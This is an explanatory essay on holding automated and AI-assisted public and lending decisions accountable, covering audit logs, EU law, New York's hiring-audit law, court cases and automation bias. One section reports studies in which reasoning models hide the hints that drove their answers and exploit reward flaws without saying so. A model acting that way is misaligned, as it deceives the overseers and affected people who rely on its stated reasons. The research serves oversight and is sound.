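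The audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement, as one would expect if sanctions deter only deliberate wrongdoing. A forum has to examine the decisions themselves to find honest mistakes like those of Colorado's programmers.

### What automation changes

Software makes that examination easier in some ways. An auditor can rerun a program on last year's data, but an officer cannot decide last year's case again as if for the first time. The auditor can also test the program on invented cases. For the South African bank test, an auditor could have entered pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had received a deposit for a funeral. Running thousands of such pairs would take little effort, and could have revealed the fault before any real applicant lost a grant.

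A test is informative only if the program behaves the same way in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. A test may also differ from real use for innocent reasons. A supplier may have updated the model since the decision, or a database may have changed. Some AI models also give different answers to the same question because they choose their words partly at random. An auditor who reruns a case and gets a different answer may not know which of these was the cause.

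Automation can weaken complaints. A claimant who knows that an officer disbelieved her can object, but if a risk score selected her for review, she may see only a routine letter and have no reason to suspect the software. She also cannot see that the same thing happened to hundreds of other people, which may be the best evidence of a fault. The forum then receives few complaints and may conclude that the system works well.

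### What a record must hold

A forum needs at least five things to reconstruct an automated decision. The table gives a hypothetical example of each, for a case in which software helped the benefits office stop a payment.

| Record | Example | What a tribunal could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The claimant's attendance record and letters, as they stood at the time | Whether her medical letter had arrived |
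| Model version | Version 4.2, with its settings | Whether an update changed the result |
| Threshold | Recommend stopping payment at a score of 60 or more | Whether the office had moved the cut-off |
| Output | A score of 63 and a recommendation to stop payment | Whether the software or the officer made the mistake |
| Human action | An officer opened the file for 40 seconds and accepted the recommendation | Whether anyone used the discretion the law requires |

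An AI agent needs a longer record that includes each document it consulted, each step it took and the identity under which it acted. The office should also be able to search its records across cases, which New Zealand's benefits ministry could not do.

Even a complete record of one case does not explain why the threshold was 60, or who chose it. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh address this in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They treat an automated decision as the result of a long process, and recommend keeping records at each of its four stages:

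- Commissioning covers why the organisation wanted the system, what it asked for and which risks it considered.
- Model building covers the choice of data, the training and the tests.
- Decision-making covers the individual cases, including what staff did with the output.
- Investigation covers how the organisation checks the system and what it does about the faults it finds.

Their approach, which they call reviewability, borrows from judicial review, where a court examines how a public body reached its decision as well as what it decided. It does not require explaining every calculation inside a model. If the office bought a fraud detector and used it to judge excuses, the commissioning record could reveal the problem without any mathematics. They also want records that suit the people who will use them, because a tribunal that receives a million lines of raw log data may still be unable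 to question the office.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires much less. Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect, those systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. They include many systems used for public benefits and hiring. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 specifies the logs' contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

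For a benefits system, a developer could therefore satisfy Article 12 with logs that omit one of the five items in the table, such as how the officer used the recommendation. Other articles require developers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short, since the Ombudsman reported on Australia's unlawful cancellations about three years after the law changed. But if everything were kept for ever, thieves or curious officials could misuse the medical letters and bank records in the logs.

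### Committing to a rule in advance

An office that keeps its own logs might alter them, or change its rule after seeing who would lose under it. Publishing the rule might help fraudsters avoid detection, and would not prove that the office had used the published version.

Joshua Kroll and six co-authors propose a way round this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The office fixes its rule beforehand and later proves that it applied the rule, without revealing what the rule is. In the benefits office, the procedure would go roughly like this:

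1. The office writes its rule as a program, P, which includes the threshold.
2. It picks a long random number, r, and uses a standard cryptographic function to turn P and r into a string of characters, c = Commit(P, r). It publishes c, which is called a commitment. Nobody can feasibly work out P from c, and the office cannot feasibly find a different rule that would fit the same c. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely rules and testing each guess against c.
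3. When a claimant's case comes up, the office applies the program to her data, x, and gets a decision, d = P(x).
4. The office gives her a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the office knows a P and an r for which Commit(P, r) = c and P(x) = d.
5. The claimant, or an adviser, checks the proof with a public program. If the office used a different rule, the check will almost certainly fail.
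6. If she goes to court, the judge can order the office to disclose P and r in private, and can confirm that they produce c.

A common illustration of step 4 is a picture book in which the reader has to find a small figure in a crowd. A reader who has found it can cover the page with a huge sheet of card that has a hole showing only the figure. This proves that they found it without revealing where it is on the page.

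Suppose the threshold in the committed rule is 60 and the claimant scored 58. An official who dislikes her cannot lower the threshold to 55 for her case, because the altered rule would not match c. The office could also publish commitments to each claimant's data, so outsiders could check the proofs without seeing anyone's medical history.

Lotteries need a further safeguard, since an agency could rerun a random draw until it liked the result. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the results of the American lottery for immigrant visas because, through a programming error, most of the winners had applied in the first two days. Kroll and his co-authors discuss this case and propose that an agency commit to its program in advance and take its random numbers from a source that no interested party controls.

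Such a proof shows that the office followed its rule, but not that the rule is lawful, sensible or fair. South Africa's bank check and Colorado's limits on cancer patients would have passed if the computers applied them consistently. A rule could single out one claimant by her reference number. The office would have to write that into P before making the commitment, but it could do so for most claimants because it already knows who they are.

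The office can prove more about the rule if somebody specifies what to prove. It could show that changing a claimant's recorded sex never changes the result. The rule could still discriminate, because part-time work or a gap in employment may reveal much the same information. Somebody still has to make a judgment about fairness to decide which property matters.

The proof also does not establish that the data were true, or that the office did what the program recommended. If an officer makes the final decision, the proof covers only the score the officer saw. Producing the proof takes far more computing than making the decision, so the method is easier to use for a simple formula than for a large AI model. It is most useful where people broadly accept the rule but suspect officials of making exceptions. It cannot replace the reasons the office owes the claimant.

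### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly independent audit of certain hiring and promotion software, publish the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

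Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion, which includes software whose output counts for more than any other criterion. Two employers can therefore use the same product while the law covers only one of them, depending on how each says it weighs the results. An employer that published nothing might not use such software, might consider its software exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count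 employers who comply but not those who don't. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

The published reports were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The software may treat people fairly, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit that relied on a published audit could cost much more. For an employer with bad results, the gain from not publishing, b, may easily exceed p × S, especially if p is close to zero.

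The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that p was very low. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the city relied mainly on complaints, but that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to its hotline about hiring software never reached the department responsible. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, staff told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

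The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These companies had published bias audits, so the city had not searched for employers that hadn't published one.

Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The lack of evidence means little when most test complaints went astray. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of the bias audits. It refused to research why it received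 so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Even a hotline that works well will not bring in complaints from job seekers who never learn that software rejected them.

### Public registers of algorithms

A register can give people some of the information they need to complain. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its own agencies use, under a different law, Local Law 35. City & State (2026) reported in August, in an article about another audit by the state Comptroller, that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson said the list published in March contained a record number of tools. Readers can't tell from the list alone whether the increase means that agencies are reporting more fully, using more software, or both.

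Britain's register uses a common form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which public bodies describe what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how it affects decisions. In February 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for central government departments when their tools significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. This duty is government policy rather than a statute that a claimant could enforce.

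Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had only 33 records in January. Departments have added more since, but, as in New York, the number of entries is little evidence of compliance without a count of the tools that should be listed. An auditor could estimate how many are missing by choosing departments at random, comparing their software contracts with the register and asking about any tools not listed.

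Some gaps are deliberate because the standard allows exemptions, such as for national security. Even a full entry describes a tool only in general terms, so a claimant can learn from it that the office uses a risk score, but not whether the score affected her case.

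## Giving reasons for an automated decision

A claimant may learn from a public register that the benefits office uses a risk score, but she needs to know why her payment was stopped to challenge the decision. If the office writes only "Your payment has stopped", she has to guess why. If it writes that she missed an appointment on 4 March and that her medical letter covers only the following week, she can reply that the doctor wrote down the wrong date. A tribunal can then ask whether she did miss the appointment, and whether she had a reasonable excuse.

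The duty to give reasons also limits what the office can decide. An officer who wants to punish her for talking to a newspaper cannot say so in the letter, so he needs a lawful ground that fits her file, and there may not be one. He can invent one, but somebody can check it. If he writes that she missed an appointment, the attendance record may show that she was there.

### How courts use reasons

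American courts can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The U.S. Supreme Court explained what this means in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had scrapped a rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency concluded that the rule might achieve little for the roughly $1 billion it would cost.

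The Court agreed that if the belts were useless, that might be a reason to stop allowing them. But the agency still believed that airbags worked, and it had never considered requiring airbags alone. In court, the manufacturers suggested reasons for rejecting that option, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The Court refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them.

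According to the opinion, a rule is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It is also arbitrary if the explanation is too implausible to be attributed to a difference of view or to the agency's expertise. Relying on factors Congress did not intend breaches the agency's mandate, while the other faults are failures of reasoning. Judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's, even if they think the agency chose poorly.

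The rule that an agency must stand by its original reasons comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). As the Yale Journal on Regulation explains, the agency cannot add new reasons during the lawsuit, and the court cannot uphold the decision for reasons of its own. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). The department had ended a programme that protected from deportation some immigrants who had arrived as children, and nine months later a new secretary defended the decision on largely different grounds. The Court held that she could elaborate on the original reasons or make a new decision, but could not attach new reasons to the old one.

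An agency that loses in this way can often reach the same result again with a better explanation. But the rule gives officials a reason to work out their grounds before they act, when they can still change their minds.

Applied to software, the rule would treat two kinds of later explanation differently. If the benefits office kept the model and the claimant's data, it could calculate after her appeal how the model produced the score, and this would be evidence about the original decision. If it instead asked a language model to write a justification after the appeal arrived, the result would be closer to the manufacturers' arguments about small cars. An American agency would also have to justify its choice of system. *State Farm* suggests that an agency that stopped payments at a score of 60 should be able to explain why it chose that score and why it rejected obvious alternatives.

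### When expecting to give reasons improves judgment

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to somebody else. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn about this before they form an opinion, and if the audience:

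- has views they do not know,
- wants an accurate judgment,
- cares about how they reached it rather than only about the result,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason for asking.

People who know what the audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. If they don't know, they have to anticipate several possible objections. If people learn that they must explain a decision only after making it, they tend to defend it. Even the right audience may not help people who don't know a better method, and it can make some mistakes worse, such as giving weight to irrelevant details because ignoring them would look careless.

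Tetlock later told Beck, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. However, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, reports that accountability has many desirable effects, but warns that the findings do not always apply to public administration.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, give one reason for that caution. In most experiments, people who had to justify their procedure did not know which procedures the evaluator approved of, so they had to think broadly. Real organisations often have a manual, and an official can satisfy a reviewer by following it even when it is wrong. A study of professional regulators, summarised by the research project Accountable Governance, found that accountability improved how accurately they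 recalled information and stopped them from giving too much weight to what they read last. But the researchers had kept the task ambiguous, so the study does not show that accountability helps when officials have a manual to follow.

Accountability can also change what people say without changing how they think, as a National Academies book notes of intelligence analysts. A thorough letter from the benefits office is therefore only weak evidence that an officer thought thoroughly. A scoring program does not become more careful because somebody may question its output. The duty to give reasons can improve an automated decision only by influencing the people who choose the data and the cut-off. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest telling them about this duty before they choose.

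### Three explanations of a refused loan

A woman who earns £27,000 a year applies for a loan. She owes £8,000 and has lived at her address for eight months. The lender gives two points for each £1,000 of income, subtracts one for each £1,000 of debt, and adds half a point for each month at the address. Her score is 54 − 8 + 4 = 50, and the lender requires 56.

A second lender has a simpler system and refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000. The table compares three explanations that she might receive.

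| Explanation | What the lender writes | What she can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reason (second lender) | "We require an income of at least £30,000." | Her recorded income, exceptions made for other people, and the rule itself |
| List of feature weights (first lender) | "Income +54, debt −8, time at address +4; total 50, required 56." | Each recorded fact, and the use or weight of each feature |
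| Counterfactual (either lender) | "With £3,000 more income you would have been accepted." | Her recorded income, and a second refusal if she earns £3,000 more and nothing else has changed |

The rule-based reason is the easiest to argue with because the same rule applies to everyone. If the lender made an exception for somebody else who earned £27,000, the applicant can ask why. She can also complain to a regulator that the minimum income excludes many part-time workers who would repay.

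She learns more about her own case from the list of weights. If she has already repaid £6,000 of her debt, the correct score is 56 and she should get the loan. She can also object that counting months at an address penalises people who rent. But she cannot learn from the list why the lender treats time at an address as a sign of reliability, or why it requires 56 points. Many machine-learning models have no fixed weights of this kind. Software then has to estimate how much each feature contributed to the result, and different methods can produce different lists for the same refusal.

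American lenders must already give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, but federal rules do not require them to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant. The first lender could therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without mentioning any points.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it as a way to explain a decision without disclosing the model. It gives the applicant something to aim for, and it can expose an error, since an applicant who earns £31,000 will know that the lender has the wrong figure. But the same explanation is true of both lenders, so the applicant cannot tell from it which kind she is dealing with. With the first, she could also qualify by repaying £6,000 or by staying at her address for another year, but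 neither would help with the second.

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk argues that counterfactuals help people get what they want but give them little to scrutinise. Someone chooses which of the possible changes to mention, and the recipient has to accept that choice on authority. Her most serious example is a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents what they must do to get their child back, which might be to move house or get mental health treatment. Parents could hardly refuse, even if nobody could explain how the change would make the child safer.

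Human social workers also tell parents what to change, but Pamuk replies that parents can question a social worker, whose advice is more likely to make sense to them. She adds that people who follow an algorithm's advice make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. An agency could partly address the first point by sending each counterfactual with the name of an official who can explain and change it.

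Pamuk proposes that governments justify the whole system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that people have settled politically. Such a justification could show that a scoring system refuses too many renters. But it would not help the woman with the loan discover that the lender had recorded her debt wrongly, so she also needs an explanation of her own case.

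### Secret scores in American courts

Two American cases concern scores whose formulas belonged to private companies. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results. The company SAS calculated the scores and kept its equations and code secret. The district wanted to dismiss teachers with low scores, and the teachers' union sued.

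In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith held that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that this denied them due process. Teachers had no way to check their scores, and the district did not check them. Correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, because the system compared them. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body could not use a secret algorithm and still treat its employees fairly, it should stop using the algorithm.

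The judge rejected the teachers' separate claim that the system was too irrational for the district to use at all. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The ruling therefore decided only whether the teachers had a case, not whether the district had broken the law.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had reached a different result in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after a judge considered, among other things, his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates a person's risk of committing another crime. The developer would not disclose how the program weighed the answers to its questions. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score he did not understand.

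The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into the score and that the score was only one consideration. But it required that judges in future cases receive written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies had raised concerns about how such programs classify minority offenders. It also said judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.

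The court could distinguish a score that supports a decision from one that largely makes it, and in Houston a teacher could lose her job over a low score. But Loomis's right to check the answers was of limited use, because a defendant may agree that the program recorded his age at first arrest correctly and still want to argue that the program gives it too much weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

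After Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge also said he would have imposed the same one without the score. He may have been right, but an agency that gave a new justification at that stage would have faced the *Chenery* rule, which exists partly because people can easily believe afterwards that a doubtful reason made no difference.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the SCHUFA ruling, these decisions include credit scores on which a lender "draws strongly". The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the later *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025.

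A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had judged that she could not afford it. But the score the firm gave CK showed very good credit standing. The firm told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that saying more would reveal a trade secret.

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna said CK needed the data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the firm was telling the truth.

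The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had "actually applied". The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the firm had used. The complexity of the system did not excuse the firm from explaining it. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a counterfactual might be sufficient. If there really were two different results, the firm would also have to explain the difference between them.

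The firm also could not refuse simply because of trade secrets or other people's data. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much CK could see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law. This gives applicants an option that Houston's teachers did not have, since the authority can examine the formula without publishing it. An authority with the real calculation could also discover that the firm had described the wrong one, which CK could not have done from a single-sentence counterfactual.

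Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of an AI system. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of certain systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

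Article 86 can apply even when a person makes the final decision, which makes it broader than the GDPR right. But a bank might comply by writing that a model produced a risk score, that an employee considered the score with the applicant's income, and that the score was the main ground for refusal. This would explain the model's role but not why the score was high. Courts will have to decide whether the "main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the score. If courts decide they do not, an applicant may learn more from an explanation under the GDPR, if it covers her case.

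### Arbitrary rules used everywhere

An explanation may show that a system decided for a bad reason. For example, a machine-learning model may learn a pattern that exists only by chance in its training data, and then refuse people who happen to fit it. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one arbitrary refusal need not be a serious moral wrong, since people have no general right to good decisions from every employer or lender. In their view, the wrong arises mainly when many institutions use the same system, so that the same people lose a broad range of opportunities for no good reason.

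Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, all three will refuse about 100 of these people. If all three lenders buy the same model, they will all refuse the same 10,000. Each lender's error rate and the total of 30,000 wrong refusals are the same in both cases, so an audit of one lender would not reveal the difference.

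Some evidence suggests that failures do cluster. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Creel, compared commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. All the available systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This is indirect evidence about lending, because classifying text, images or speech is a different task from deciding whether to grant a loan.

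The opposite view is that consistency makes software less arbitrary than people. Two loan officers may treat identical applicants differently, and either may be harsher before lunch than after. A fixed model gives the same result for the same data, which removes favouritism and makes decisions easier to predict. Lovett, as described earlier, holds that a rule is not arbitrary if it is known and reliably enforced.

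But a lender could always refuse people whose surnames have an even number of letters. The rule would be predictable, but it would have nothing to do with repaying a loan. Consistency prevents lenders from treating like cases differently, but it doesn't make a rule without a good reason any less arbitrary. If every lender adopts the rule, consistency makes the harm worse, because the same applicants are refused everywhere. An applicant who meets a prejudiced officer can try another bank, where the officers may have different prejudices.

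Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions so that the same people do not always lose. For example, lenders could accept a random share of applicants who score just below the cut-off. This would spread the losses, but an applicant who lost the draw would have nothing to contest. The lender would have to justify the lottery itself, perhaps by showing that the score cannot reliably distinguish people so close to the cut-off. Using several independently built models would avoid this problem but cost more.

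Their argument fits private lenders better than public bodies. A claimant has no rival benefits office to apply to, so one arbitrary rule is enough to deny her benefits altogether. A public body also holds its power for a purpose somebody else set, and owes her a reason connected with that purpose even if its mistake affects nobody else.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

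A language model can write a fluent, plausible explanation for any decision, but the explanation may not be what researchers call faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic traced the internal calculations of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

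Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether this text is faithful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The experiment worked as follows:

1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint added. In one version, the user claimed to think a certain answer was right. In another, the answer appeared in data attached to the question.
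3. They selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests that the hint had influenced it.
4. They checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged using the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The rates were lower, at 20 and 29 per cent, for hints that involved something improper, such as information the model should not have had. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings, each with a flaw that the models could exploit to earn rewards. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

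A lender could have the same problem. If a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode but explains the refusal with a sensible paragraph about her income, neither she nor the lender can tell from the paragraph that the postcode mattered.

However, these hints were so easy to use that a model may not need to write anything down to follow them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. With these harder hints, the written reasoning almost always revealed the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be more trustworthy for a complicated calculation than for a simple bias, which is often what an applicant most needs to discover.

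Newer results vary widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 models with publicly available weights and found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 40 to 90 per cent of the cases where it changed the answer. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned hints about 88 per cent of the time, but the final answers did so only about 29 per cent of the time. In a follow-up study, Young judged the same responses by three methods and got overall acknowledgement rates from about 70 to 83 per cent, so small differences between studies mean little.

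*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports a related difference in how often models follow instructions, such as avoiding a particular word, in their reasoning and in their final answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 3 per cent of the time in its reasoning and about 62 per cent in its final answers. A model that cannot easily control its reasoning may also be less able to hide something there. Both studies suggest that a forum should ask for the reasoning text as well as the letter the applicant received, though the reasoning can also leave out factors that affected the decision.

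### Whether people are any better

Human officials also give reasons that are not their real ones. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Officials also lie about their reasons. According to Lawfare, Chief Justice John Roberts found that the Trump administration's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was a pretext.

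Nobody requires officials always to reveal the true cause of their decisions, so software should not have to either. A stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the decision. If a benefits office stops a payment and writes that a medical letter arrived too late, a tribunal can check the date and decide whether lateness justifies stopping the payment. The office will also find it harder to ignore lateness in the next case. For this to work with a language model, the office has to adopt the model's explanation as its own and accept the consequences if it is false.

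The reply does less to justify relying on the explanation to find hidden bias. Officers have different biases, and a claimant can ask for another officer, whereas one model may apply the same unstated reason to every file. An officer can also be cross-examined, and punished for lying. The census case shows that a court can sometimes uncover a pretext from documents and the order of events. Questioning a model produces only more text, which may be no more faithful than the first explanation.

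But the lender can test a model with paired applications, as an auditor could have tested South Africa's bank check. It would be hard to test an officer this way. If changing only the postcode makes refusals much rarer over many runs, the postcode affected the decision, even if every letter gave the applicant's income as the reason.

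## Whether a human reviewer keeps the decision accountable

Governments and companies often answer worries about software by promising that a person will make the final decision, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has done with its model for selecting benefit claims. If a person does make the final decision, the ordinary chain of accountability from the officer up to the minister still applies, and the software's recommendation has the same status as any other document in the file.

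The promise means little unless the officer could really have decided otherwise. That takes at least five things:

- Information: the officer can see the claimant's evidence, including her medical letter, as well as the recommendation.
- Time: an officer who has to clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.
- Competence: the officer knows what the law counts as a reasonable excuse and what kinds of mistake the software makes.
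- Authority to depart from the output: the computer system accepts a different decision, and so do the officer's managers.
- A reason to depart from it: disagreeing with the software does not cost the officer a bonus or a reprimand.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) how someone can have the right to decide, which they call formal authority, without effective control over the decision, which they call real authority. A superior who knows nothing about the options will usually accept what an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior could have refused.

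In their model, the superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior decides. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior approves the proposal, so the subordinate has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e.

If an officer signs every decision but properly reads only one file in ten, and software makes a recommendation in every case, the software in effect decides the other 90 per cent.

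The model also helps explain why reviewers stop reading. Let B be the value of the right decision, and α the probability that the recommendation is right. Reading the file gains B × (1 − α × e) on average. If the software always makes a recommendation (e = 1) and is right 60 per cent of the time, reading gains 0.4B. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, reading gains only 0.02B, a twentieth as much. It may therefore be sensible for an officer to read every file when the software is poor but very few when it is good, and the remaining mistakes then go through unseen.

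In Aghion and Tirole's model, closely supervised subordinates put less effort into finding good proposals because they expect to be overruled. Software calculates a score the same way no matter how often officers reject it. The main argument for leaving a subordinate alone therefore doesn't apply to software, and the drawback of review is mostly the staff time it takes.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to the AI models that companies buy to advise their managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the right to approve decisions. Part of that authority lies with the vendor, which trains the model towards certain values before selling access to it. The customer can change its instructions to the model but not this training. Park calls this arrangement "stacked delegation".

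To measure the effect, Park gave several models 20 business decisions with two options each. The models included versions of Meta's Llama from before and after such training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when new circumstances justified a change. A manager who doubts a recommendation and asks the model to reconsider may therefore get the same answer whether or not the doubt is justified. No managers took part, so the results cover only the advice reviewers receive, not what they do with it.

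### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely on a machine's cues instead of finding and weighing information themselves. It produces errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. An officer who stops a payment on the software's recommendation, despite a valid medical letter in the file, makes an error of commission.

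In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice about another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

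Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice 3.92 times out of six, even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make them check it.

The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. An office could likewise report that software has made its officers more accurate, even though they approve most of the software's mistakes.

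Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a similar task. They held some students accountable and varied what those students had to answer for. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Holding students accountable for how fast they responded or how well they tracked the target did not reduce these errors. A benefits office that holds its reviewers accountable for the number of files they clear should therefore not expect them to question the software more often.

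Unlike with the students, imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried it in a simulated cockpit. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The experimenters' demand may have added little because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, whereas the students had nothing else at stake. The finding about pilots' feelings is weaker evidence of cause, because careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

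*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified enemies in simulated combat, and its findings are consistent with the other results for students. Participants made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time than with one that was right 80 per cent of the time, but the difference disappeared when they were held accountable. None of these experiments tested anyone in the position of an officer who has reviewed the same kind of case for five years and has rarely seen the software fail.

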